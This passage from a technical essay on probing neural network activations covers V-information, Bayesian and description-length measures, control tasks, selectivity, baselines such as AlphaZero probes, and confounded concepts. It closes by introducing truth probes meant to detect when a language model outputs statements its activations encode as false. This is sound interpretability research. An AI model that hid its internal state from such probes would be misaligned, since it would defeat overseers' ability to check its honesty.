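| Part of speech (fine) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Measured by subtraction, layer 2 has 0.04 bits less information about coarse parts of speech than layer 1. The gap is half as large under conditional probing. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its word vectors, subtraction suggests that part-of-speech information declines in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already available from the word vectors declines, while the information that depends on context remains into much deeper layers.

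The sentiment figure for layer 1 falls from 0.18 to 0.17. Exact values could not fall here, so the drop reflects imperfect fitting, limited data or rounding. Differences of 0.01 bits elsewhere in the table therefore mean little. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) extends the method by also reporting a ceiling, which is how much can be predicted from the full input.

### A reader with finite data

V-entropy refers to the best member of the family, but a researcher has to find a good member from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, include this limit in the measure. Their reader starts with prior beliefs about how activations relate to labels and updates them on N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is

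I_N(R→T) = H_N(T) − H_N(T|R),

where each term is the reader's average surprise after N examples, −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label. The reader's beliefs supply the probabilities, but the average uses the frequencies with which cases really occur.

Information in this sense can be negative. Suppose someone believes that two independent fair coins match two-thirds of the time. Without seeing the first coin, this person's average surprise at the second is 1 bit. After seeing the first coin it is

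−½ log₂(2/3) − ½ log₂(1/3) = 1.085 bits,

so the first coin provides −0.085 bits. Averaging over the person's own beliefs instead would give an apparent gain of 0.082 bits.

With more data, and under some technical conditions, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information if the reader's possible beliefs include the true probabilities, and V-information if they don't. Pimentel and Cotterell measured how quickly it rises for parts of speech and dependency labels in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They used probes with up to two hidden layers and 50 dataset sizes per task, from a single example to the whole annotated corpus.

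Fixed random word vectors contain the same information about parts of speech as fastText vectors, but probes needed far more data to extract it. As the data grew, the amounts extracted from the two slowly converged, most clearly in English. When there were few examples of dependency labels, the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT provided negative information because the probes overfitted their long activation vectors, while fastText provided positive information. So a ranking of representations can depend on how many examples the probe has.

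### Linear or nonlinear probes

Hewitt uses a thought experiment about three boxes to argue that the reader should have some limit. Each box takes a logic puzzle with many true-or-false variables, of a kind that nobody knows a fast general method for solving. The first box prints a solution. The second prints the solution in the made-up words "blep" and "fren", with a coin toss deciding which word means true. The third prints a different serial number for every puzzle. An unlimited reader could solve the puzzle from any of these outputs, but given only the serial number, it would have to do all the solving itself. Hewitt concludes that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict".

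This is an argument for a weak reader, though not necessarily a linear one. Alain and Bengio used linear probes because a network's final layer is usually linear, so the earlier layers have to make information linearly separable by the end. A more common reason for using linear probes is that a nonlinear probe might do part of the task itself. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) relies on this argument and also reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy without changing its conclusions.

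A network trained on the board game Othello provides another reason. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it to predict legal moves, and they needed nonlinear probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes work if the labels are "empty", "belongs to the player to move" and "belongs to the opponent". The colour of an occupied square is the XOR of which colour is to move and whether the piece belongs to the player to move, so a linear probe for colour meets the same obstacle as in the example with t and k. The nonlinear probes found information about the board, but the failure of the linear ones suggested that the network organises it in terms other than colour.

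*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) warns against nonlinear probes on the basis of an experiment with networks for chemistry. The paper uses linear regression to subtract information about chemical composition from the networks' activations, then tries to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe fails (R² of about −0.003), while boosted decision trees, a flexible nonlinear method, reach an R² of 0.68 to 0.95. The trees succeed because the subtraction removed only the linear part of the information and left the rest in the activations. The experiment shows how much a linear probe can miss, and it is a good reason not to remove information with one family of probes and then test for it with a stronger one.

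Others, including Pimentel and Cotterell, reject the restriction to linear probes as arbitrary. Most layers of a transformer feed into nonlinear components as well as linear ones. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for using the strongest available probe, though a perfect probe couldn't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) looks for a principled middle ground. It notes that some work on syntax already needs quadratic functions of the activations. It proposes that rotating, stretching or shifting the activations should not change what a probe family can compute. Linear and quadratic functions meet this requirement, but probes that read one neuron at a time do not, because a rotation mixes the neurons.

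Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a network stores a property, and use I_V to test it, rather than naming one correct family. This seems the most defensible position, provided that a study states its hypothesis and doesn't conclude that the network fails to encode a property just because linear probes can't extract it. The choice also depends on the study's purpose. For a monitor that has to run all the time, like those Abdelwahab and colleagues want to build, the relevant reader is the monitor itself.

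### The network component as the reader

To measure what the network itself could extract, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that reads the activations. The probe would be linear for a linear output layer, and would have a hidden layer of the same size for a component with a hidden layer. The activation (k, t XOR k) can therefore provide 0 bits about t to a linear component and 1 bit to a component with a hidden layer.

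They applied the principle to attention heads, the components through which a transformer's tokens exchange information. A head multiplies one token's activation by a matrix K and another's by a matrix Q, takes the dot product, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. Their probe does the same, with new matrices trained to give high weights to pairs of words connected in the sentence's syntax tree. To get a tree's probability, the probe multiplies the weights on its links and divides by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

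Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence contains, on average, 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. At the best layer of each model, the attention probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT (90%), 27.7 from ALBERT (89%) and 25.5 from RoBERTa (82%). The percentages are approximate because the 31.2-bit total is an estimate from a larger neural network. A probe whose two matrices had to be identical, as in some earlier work on syntax, extracted at most 23 bits, so the restriction made it miss information that a real attention head could extract.

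The results for an untrained transformer were much lower. This difference, which mutual information can't reveal, suggests that training made syntax available to attention heads. But the probe used new matrices. When Pimentel and colleagues instead used the attention weights computed by BERT's own heads, none strongly resembled syntax trees. The heads might share the syntactic information among themselves, or they might not use it. The principle therefore gives an upper limit on what a component uses, because the component's actual weights may ignore most of what its form allows it to extract.

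Researchers can also use a language model's own unembedding, the matrix that turns an activation into scores for the next token, as a reader without retraining it. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares the information that the unembedding extracts from each layer with what a trained probe extracts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures a "probe gap", the increase in accuracy when a small trained network adjusts the activation before the unembedding reads it. The paper interprets a large gap as information that is present but not yet in the form the unembedding requires. However, the small network has 512 hidden units, so part of the increase may come from its own computation.

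### Comparing two representations

Whether two networks represent their inputs in the same way also depends on the reader. Suppose one network's activation is (k, t) and the other's is (k, t XOR k), where k and t are independent fair bits. Each activation determines the other, so both have the same mutual information with any label. But the best linear map from one to the other recovers only k, which is half of the variance. A map with a hidden layer recovers all of it.

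Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, build a general measure on this idea. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are equivalent for a task Y and a family V if neither adds anything to the other:

I_V(Z₂→Y|Z₁) = I_V(Z₁→Y|Z₂) = 0.

A general measure of the similarity between two representations is how well a map from a chosen set V can reconstruct each one from the other, taking the lower of the two scores. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image networks, this score rose for every pair of layers as V grew from rotations to rotations with rescaling, and then to all linear maps with an offset.

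Several standard similarity measures also imply a particular reader. Among fully connected networks, CKA scores closely followed the reconstruction score for rotations with rescaling (R² = 0.937). The R² was 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA. Almudévar and Ortega conclude that no similarity measure suits every purpose, so researchers have to choose V for the application. They tested only image networks trained on labelled data, none of which were transformers.

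### What a failed probe shows

A fitted probe can overstate V-entropy, but it can understate it only through chance in the test data. A low score may mean that the information is absent, but it may also mean that V is too weak, the probe had too little data, the fitting went wrong or the researcher looked at the wrong layer. Hewitt describes successful probes as constructive proofs of a lower bound on what a network knows. One objection is that a network would then know more whenever someone invents a better probe. Hewitt is willing to accept that knowledge depends on the reader, but also replies that the better method existed before anyone found it.

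Failure with several families of probes is stronger evidence than failure with one. *PoolBench* (2026) finds that, in three language models, probes with hidden layers also fail on concepts for which linear probes score near chance. It concludes that a more expressive probe would not detect these concepts, but it has shown this for only one more family. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026), errors in predicting physical quantities from an image network grew in more intense conditions, and replacing the linear probe with a two-layer network or a small transformer didn't remove the problem. The paper draws the more careful conclusion that the weakness of linear probes is not the sole cause.

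A model's behaviour sometimes shows that a probe has missed information. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) fits probes to predict which of five ingredients a model will leave out of a dish. At layer 8, linear and nonlinear probes are both 77.4% accurate, no better than the baseline, and accuracy improves only modestly in the middle layers. Yet the model's generated text conveys the constraints better than the probes do, so the model must have access, at some point while writing, to information that the probes couldn't extract.

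In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) examined a failed probe in detail. Sion tested whether the language model Gemma-4-31B represents the option it is about to reject. Each prompt describes a small graph in which actions A and B lead along separate paths to rewards, and the model has to choose the better action. The probe had to use the activation just before the answer to pick out the second state on the unchosen path from six candidates. Sion fixed the method and the criterion for success in advance.

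The test used 293 pairs of graphs that differed in the unchosen path. The probe was right about both members of a pair 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for independent guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used features of the prompt and the model's choice. But Sion found that a probe of the same design couldn't reliably identify even states named in the prompt, including the one directly attached to the chosen action. Simple linear probes could read the model's choice with 97% to 100% accuracy. The failed probe compared activations with fixed vectors for the state labels, and it couldn't tell the labels apart using those vectors. Sion therefore treats the result as a failure of the measurement pipeline and not as proof that Gemma has no representation of the alternative.

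Replacing the fixed vectors with the model's activations at each label raised the score to about 69%, but this result was no easier to interpret. Only two states were possible at that depth, so a probe could identify the chosen state and infer the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 82%.

Sion then designed pairs of graphs in which two states on the unchosen path swap roles, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The choice and the candidates' activations stay the same, so the probe cannot infer the answer from either. Its accuracy was 47.9%, where chance is 50%. This result was also inconclusive, because the probe reached only 39.9% on a positive control, a task that an adequate probe should pass, below the required 80%. With a better layer and more training data, it reached 88.6% on that control and 75.6% at identifying the continuation of the chosen path,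 but still only 52.1% (95% interval 48.0% to 55.7%) on the unchosen path.

This last failure is more informative because the same kind of probe had passed both controls. It makes a large effect unlikely for this probe in this condition, but a small effect is still possible. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 families of graphs would have only a 35% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point advantage, and decided not to run it. The result also doesn't extend to every condition. Accuracy was 70.3% when the prompt gave the differing rules before the candidates, although the candidates' activations could also differ in that case.

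## Control tasks and description length as checks on the probe

A low probe score can mislead, and so can a high one, because a flexible probe may have learned the task from its own training labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) check for this by training the same probe on labels that the network can't have learned.

### A random label for every word

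Their main task uses an English corpus with 45 part-of-speech tags and about 40,000 training sentences. To build the control task, they give each word in the vocabulary one tag at random, drawing common tags more often than rare ones. Every occurrence of the word then gets that tag, whatever the context. They train the same kind of probe on these labels and compute

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

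A probe can learn the control task because each word always has the same label. But the labels are random, so nothing the network learned about English helps to predict them. The probe has to recognise each word from its activation and memorise that word's label. On words outside its training data, it does no better than chance.

The table gives results for the first context-dependent layer of ELMo, the three-layer language model that Hewitt later used for conditional probing.

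| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The gain on the real tags could therefore come from the probe's greater ability to memorise. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to keep probes simple, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

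Hewitt and Liang also built a control for predicting which word each word depends on. They randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. A simpler probe was more selective (6.6) but scored only 89.0% on the real task. They accept that a researcher might still prefer the probe with the hidden layer here, because it extracts syntactic information that the simpler probe misses.

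### Layers in a different order

Selectivity changes the comparison between ELMo's layers. These are the results for linear probes on part-of-speech tags. The untrained network has random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

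The probe on layer 1 has the highest accuracy, and the probe on layer 2 is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network. But the probe on layer 2 has the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use word identity to predict parts of speech and that word identity is harder to read from layer 2. A probe on layer 2 would then have to rely more on what the network computed from the context.

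Layer 2 is 5.4 points more selective than layer 1 because accuracy falls by 6.0 points on the random tags and by only 0.6 on the real ones. The probe's accuracy on layer 2 is therefore less likely to come from memorisation, but this doesn't show that layer 2 has more information about parts of speech, since a layer can become more selective just by encoding less information about which word is being processed.

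A probe can do better on the control task than on the real one when word identity is easy to read from the representations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measures selectivity as two language models train. For the length and depth of grammatical dependencies, selectivity is negative at every checkpoint, because these properties depend on context while the control labels depend only on the word. Selectivity still rises steadily during training, so a negative value doesn't mean the model has learned nothing about the property.

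### Is memorisation a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues object that a lookup table solves the control task with no learned parameters. It returns the training label for any word it has seen and the most common label for any other word. Its accuracy is

1 − (share of new words) × (error rate when guessing the most common label).

If 3% of the words in the test set are new and guessing is wrong for 85% of them, the table scores 97.5%. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. But they argue that memorisation is part of linguistic competence, since people have to learn the words of a language. The control task also removes ambiguity by giving each word the same tag everywhere, whereas in English "love" can be a noun or a verb.

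Hewitt and Liang already allow for the lookup table, because they designed the task to require memorisation and describe the same ceiling on accuracy. The point about competence is stronger, since knowing that "the" is a determiner is grammatical knowledge. But a probing study is meant to find out what the network has learned, and a probe can learn that "the" is a determiner from its own training labels. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) show that looking up words in the training data gives the right part of speech for 86% of English words in the test data, without any neural network.

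The two sides also disagree about the probes' errors. The probe with a large hidden layer often mislabelled singular names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as plural because of the final -s, and the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combines two signals that the network keeps separate, one for plurality and one for being a name. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe gives fewer misleading results overall. That is a good reason to use it to estimate how much information the network holds, but not to find out how the network organises that information.

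*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task is due to the probe alone. A probe that works by prompting a language model scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it would be the worst probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The assumption is too strong. The probe must learn the random labels itself, but to apply them it also has to identify the words, which it does from the network's activations.

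### Zhu and Rudzicz's equivalence

Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions, which remove information from the activation and leave the labels alone. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions. Write C for the control label and T for the real one. Since a cross-entropy is the true uncertainty plus the probe's average divergence (KL), subtracting the real task's from the control task's gives

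H_q(C|R) − H_q(T|R) = H(C) − H(T) + I(T;R) − I(C;R) + KL_C − KL_T.

If C is independent of R, then I(C;R) is zero, which leaves I(T;R), a constant, and the difference between two divergences. The estimated gain from a control function has an error of the same form, and Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two errors differ only by terms irrelevant to the choice of probe.

This requires measuring selectivity by cross-entropy rather than accuracy. The control function's output must also be independent of the original activation, and probes with the same settings must fit the real task equally well in both methods.

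The independence condition doesn't hold for the control tasks above. Once the random tags are fixed, the word determines C, and the activation usually identifies the word. I(C;R) is then equal to H(C), and the equation becomes

H_q(C|R) − H_q(T|R) = KL_C − KL_T − H(T|R).

With perfect probes, both divergences are zero and the difference is −H(T|R), which can't be positive, so a perfect probe is never selective. Positive selectivity arises because the random labels are harder for the probe to learn than the real ones.

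Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria on more than 10,000 probe configurations for multilingual BERT. The rank correlation between selectivity, measured by accuracy, and gain, measured by cross-entropy, was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Correlations this low mean that the two criteria often rank probes differently, though Zhu and Rudzicz describe the agreement as high because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlate no better (0.06 to 0.18). They don't report a correlation with both criteria measured by cross-entropy, which is the case their derivation covers.

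### Paying for labels while the probe learns

If selectivity reflects how hard labels are to learn, one can try to measure that difficulty directly. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures it in bits. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives a label the probability p, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total number of bits, called the codelength, has to include the bits needed for him to obtain it.

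With an online code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree on its design, its random starting weights and the training procedure. She sends the first t₁ labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train on these labels and get identical probes, which Alice uses to encode the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has everything:

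L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 800 examples, each with one of two possible labels. One probe learns the real labels, and another learns labels assigned at random to each distinct word. The description lengths might be as follows.

| Examples | Real: bits per label | Real: cost | Random: bits per label | Random: cost |
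|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Total | | 290 | | 560 |

Sending all the labels without a model would take 800 bits. Suppose that after training on all 800 examples, both probes need 0.1 bits per label, or 80 bits in total. The final probes fit their labels equally well, but the random labels take almost twice as many bits to send (560 compared with 290) because the probe learned them more slowly. Voita and Titov treat the codelength minus the final 80 bits as the part that describes the model. It is 210 bits for the real labels and 480 for the random ones.

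### Paying for the probe's weights

A variational code directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights. Describing m weights θ, each to a precision of ε, takes −log₂(α(θ) × εᵐ) bits. Describing every weight very precisely would waste bits, so Alice chooses a distribution β over weights that work well and draws θ from it.

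She can let other data that she has to send anyway determine the draw. This takes care of −log₂(β(θ) × εᵐ) bits of that data, which Bob can recover once he has the labels and can work out β himself. The net cost is log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)), in which the precision has cancelled out. Its average over β is the divergence of β from α, so the total is

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)],

with the average E taken over weights drawn from β. Training the probe means choosing β to make this total as small as possible.

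A weight whose prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 takes 3.3 bits to describe if β has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and 6.6 bits if the standard deviation has to be 0.01. It takes no bits if β is the same as the prior. A probe therefore has a short description if most of its weights can be left imprecise. Voita and Titov use a different prior that favours removing whole units, so training also shrinks the probe.

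### Codelengths for real and random tags

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo using a low-selectivity probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell in the table gives the result for real tags first and random tags second. Codelengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed word vectors) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
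| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This layer gives "love" the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb, so the probe can't tell which real tag is correct. This doesn't matter for its random tag, which is also the same in every sentence. The real tags still have the shorter code. Voita and Titov say that the codes for random tags are at least twice as long, but they are only 1.6 or 1.7 times as long at layer 0, compared with five to six times at layers 1 and 2.

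The pruned probes also differed in size. For layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260. Codelength depended less than accuracy on the probe's settings. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten settings, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Layer 1 has a shorter codelength than layer 2 for real tags (85 against 103), but layer 2 has higher selectivity. The rankings differ because selectivity subtracts the control result, not because codelength is measured in bits. Subtracting the real codelength from the random one also puts layer 2 ahead, 509 to 385.

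Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the layer 1 probe was 97.8% accurate for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, but the online codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits long. The online and variational codes are usually shorter for the same network. They differ for layer 2 on the task of identifying phrases that refer to the same thing, where the online code is shorter for the trained layer (55,000 against 65,000 bits) but the variational code is shorter for the untrained one (54,300 against 56,800).

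### Accuracy plotted against complexity

A codelength is the number of bits needed to describe the probe plus the number needed to encode its errors, so it depends on how the probe is encoded. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues object that a researcher can always choose a prior that favours a particular probe. If the prior for the single weight above had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, describing the weight would take no bits instead of 3.3. An online code needs no prior over weights, but its length depends on the training procedure and the amount of data.

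"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" proposes keeping accuracy and complexity separate. Researchers fit many probes to each kind of activation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a curve. The area under this curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the result in one number.

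Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1. With representation A, the best probe reaches 60% accuracy at a complexity of 0.2 and 90% at 0.8. With representation B, it reaches 80% at 0.2 and never improves. The areas under the curves, or hypervolumes, are 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54 for A and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for B. B has the larger hypervolume even though A allows the more accurate probe. The hypervolume alone doesn't show this, so they recommend always showing the curve too.

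One measure of a linear probe's complexity is the rank of its weight matrix, and another is the size of its weights. A probe's complexity can also be measured by how accurately it fits its training data after the labels have been shuffled across all word occurrences. A control task instead gives every occurrence of a word the same label and scores the probe on new data.

Considering only the simplest probes gives absurd results, because they do best on one-hot codes, which contain only the word's identity. Even when the whole curve of accuracy against complexity is considered, one-hot codes and fastText's fixed word vectors beat BERT on part-of-speech tags in Basque, Finnish and Turkish if complexity is measured by the size of the weights. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that such tasks are too easy and recommend predicting the full syntax tree. On that task, with complexity measured by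 shuffled labels, the English hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi, where the training corpus has only about 3,000 words, it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27.

### Random labels for large language models

Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes in their original form, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes them more loosely as assigning random labels to inputs. This omits the rule that a word keeps the same label every time it appears, and the test is much weaker without that rule.

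*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles the labels among the examples of a three-way task. Across 13 language models, probe accuracy is 69% to 91% with the real labels and averages 33.2%, which is chance, with the shuffled ones. This result is evidence against faults such as test labels leaking into the training data. It doesn't show that the probe is too weak to learn the real task by itself, because even a very powerful probe can't predict the labels of new examples when each example has its own random label.

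A probe with high selectivity can also give a poor estimate of information. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses a control task that gives each question a fixed random answer, and finds selectivity above 25 percentage points for all five versions of a vision-language model. For three of the five, however, the same probes give a lower bound of zero on mutual information, because their predicted probabilities have a higher cross-entropy than the base rates.

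Other studies design their controls around patterns in the data that a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning recover the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another, which preserves any link between label and position. Its control probes do no better than predicting from position alone.

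*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, argues that control tasks don't apply to it because no word appears in both the training and the test data. This stops the probe from succeeding by memorising words, but the probe could still do the counting itself if the activation contains the spelling, because a linear probe can add up letters.

Separating the training words from the test words can also distort selectivity. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, the tasks on short word sequences use different sequences for training and testing. The control probe then does worse than predicting the average, so its R² is negative, and subtracting this negative value makes the paper's selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

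### Two baselines for a chess network

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives an especially clear example of the choice of baseline. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. The researchers fitted linear probes for human chess concepts at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during training. The concepts ranged from having both bishops to the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives a position. Each is a function of the position, so no layer can contain more information about it than the board does.

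One baseline fits the same kind of probe to the network's input, the encoded board. If a probe on the network's activations beats this baseline, that is evidence that the network's computation has made the concept easier for a linear probe to read. Probes for the number of pieces on each side don't beat it, because a linear probe can read that number equally well from the board. Stockfish's score is harder to read. Early in training, probes for it have a very low r², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. After 64,000 training steps, probes from the tenth layer on reach an r² above 0.75.

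A probe that does better on a layer's activations than on the input board isn't enough to show learning. Each layer has 16,384 numbers, about twice as many as the input, and McGrath and colleagues note that even an untrained network gives the probe more numbers to work with. The comparison across training steps shows that training made the difference.

The other baseline fits a probe to a random number assigned to each position. McGrath and colleagues include it to make sure that their results reflect specific concepts and not the ease of separating arbitrary points. They removed duplicate positions, so learning the number for one position doesn't help predict the number for another, and any probe should score about zero on new positions. A probe powerful enough to work out from the raw board whether a queen is under attack would easily beat this baseline, even if the network had contributed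 nothing.

| Baseline | What a higher score is evidence for |
|---|---|
| One random label per word | Memorising words doesn't fully explain the score |
| Random labels for separate examples | The probe has found a pattern that holds for new examples |
| The network's input | The network's computation made the concept easier to read |
| An untrained network | Training made the concept easier to read |
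| A classifier that sees only word counts | The activations add something to the choice of words |

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses several controls for this reason, including shuffled labels and a classifier on weighted word counts. The conclusion can depend heavily on which control is reported. The linear probe on ELMo's second layer is 96.6% accurate on part-of-speech tags, which is 31.4 points above its score on random tags but only 0.3 points above its score on the untrained network. The layer therefore encodes parts of speech very well if "encodes" means that the probe isn't just memorising words, but hardly at all if it means that training improved the probe's accuracy.

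## Concepts that coincide in the data

A baseline can show that a probe's accuracy comes from the network's activations and not from the probe's own memory, but not which concept the probe has found. Suppose that in a set of photographs every dog is outdoors and everything else is indoors. The concepts "dog" and "outdoors" then coincide, so a researcher who fits a probe for each will use the same activations and the same labels. The two probes will be identical, with the same accuracy, cross-entropy, selectivity and codelength. In Dretske's terms, using this dataset means treating an indoor dog as an irrelevant alternative.

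Concepts that disagree on only a few inputs are nearly as hard to separate. If the labels T and U differ on a share ε of the test inputs, a probe's accuracy on T can't differ from its accuracy on U by more than ε. A probe that predicts "outdoors" perfectly gets 99% on "dog" if one photograph in a hundred breaks the pattern. Mutual information has a similar limit. By the chain rule,

I(T;R) ≤ I(T,U;R) = I(U;R) + I(T;R|U) ≤ I(U;R) + H(T|U).

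If each concept is present in half the photographs, and 1% of the photographs contain one concept but not the other, H(T|U) is 0.081 bits. An activation that preserves only "outdoors" then carries 0.919 bits of information about "dog", out of a possible 1.

Many other concepts always match the intended one on every input in the sample. An input outside the sample can take either label without affecting any score, so ten unsampled inputs allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 concepts that fit the data equally well. Most of these are arbitrary lists of inputs that nobody would propose, but a few may be as natural as the concept the researcher had in mind.

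### Style and content

In some datasets, researchers can control how far two concepts coincide. Liu, Du and colleagues did this in *Style or Content?* (2026) with English translations of the Bible, where the style is the translation and the content is the passage. They trained classifiers to identify the translation from the text. If each translation contributes different passages, a classifier can identify the translation from content alone.

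Write S for the style and C for the passage. Their overlap parameter is

α = 1 − I(C;S)/H(S).

There are k equally likely styles with the same number of passages each. A share α of each style's passages appears in all k styles, and the rest appear in only one. Someone who knows the passage therefore faces k equally likely styles with probability α, and otherwise knows the style for certain. This gives H(S|C) = α log₂ k. Since H(S) = log₂ k, the information that content has about style is

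I(C;S) = (1 − α) log₂ k.

The table shows the values for four styles. The last column, 1 − α + α/4, is the best accuracy for someone who ignores style but knows which translations contain each passage.

| Overlap α | Uncertainty left, H(S\|C) (bits) | Information, I(C;S) (bits) | Best accuracy from content alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 85% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 70% |
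| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 40% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 25% |

In the experiment with two styles, a classifier trained with no overlap was 94.9% accurate on test data with no overlap and 55.3% accurate with full overlap, where guessing gets 50%. A classifier trained with full overlap stayed between 85.9% and 88.6% at every level of overlap in the test data. When each classifier was tested on data that matched its training data, the second scored eight points lower than the first, although it had learned far more about style.

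Liu and colleagues then tried to match passages across translations using the classifiers' internal vectors. They succeeded more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained with no overlap and less than 10% of the time for those trained with full overlap. The training data could affect the vectors this way because Liu and colleagues trained the whole network. In a probing study the network stays fixed, so better data can change what the probe relies on but not what the activations contain. The formula also treats two different passages as unrelated even when they describe the same event, so it can understate how much the subject matter reveals.

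### Truth and its rivals

Several research groups have fitted probes to tell true statements from false ones, hoping to detect when a language model outputs something that its activations encode as false. In such data, truth coincides with many other properties, and a probe may detect one of those instead. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but it is also likely text, and it names two places that are often mentioned together.

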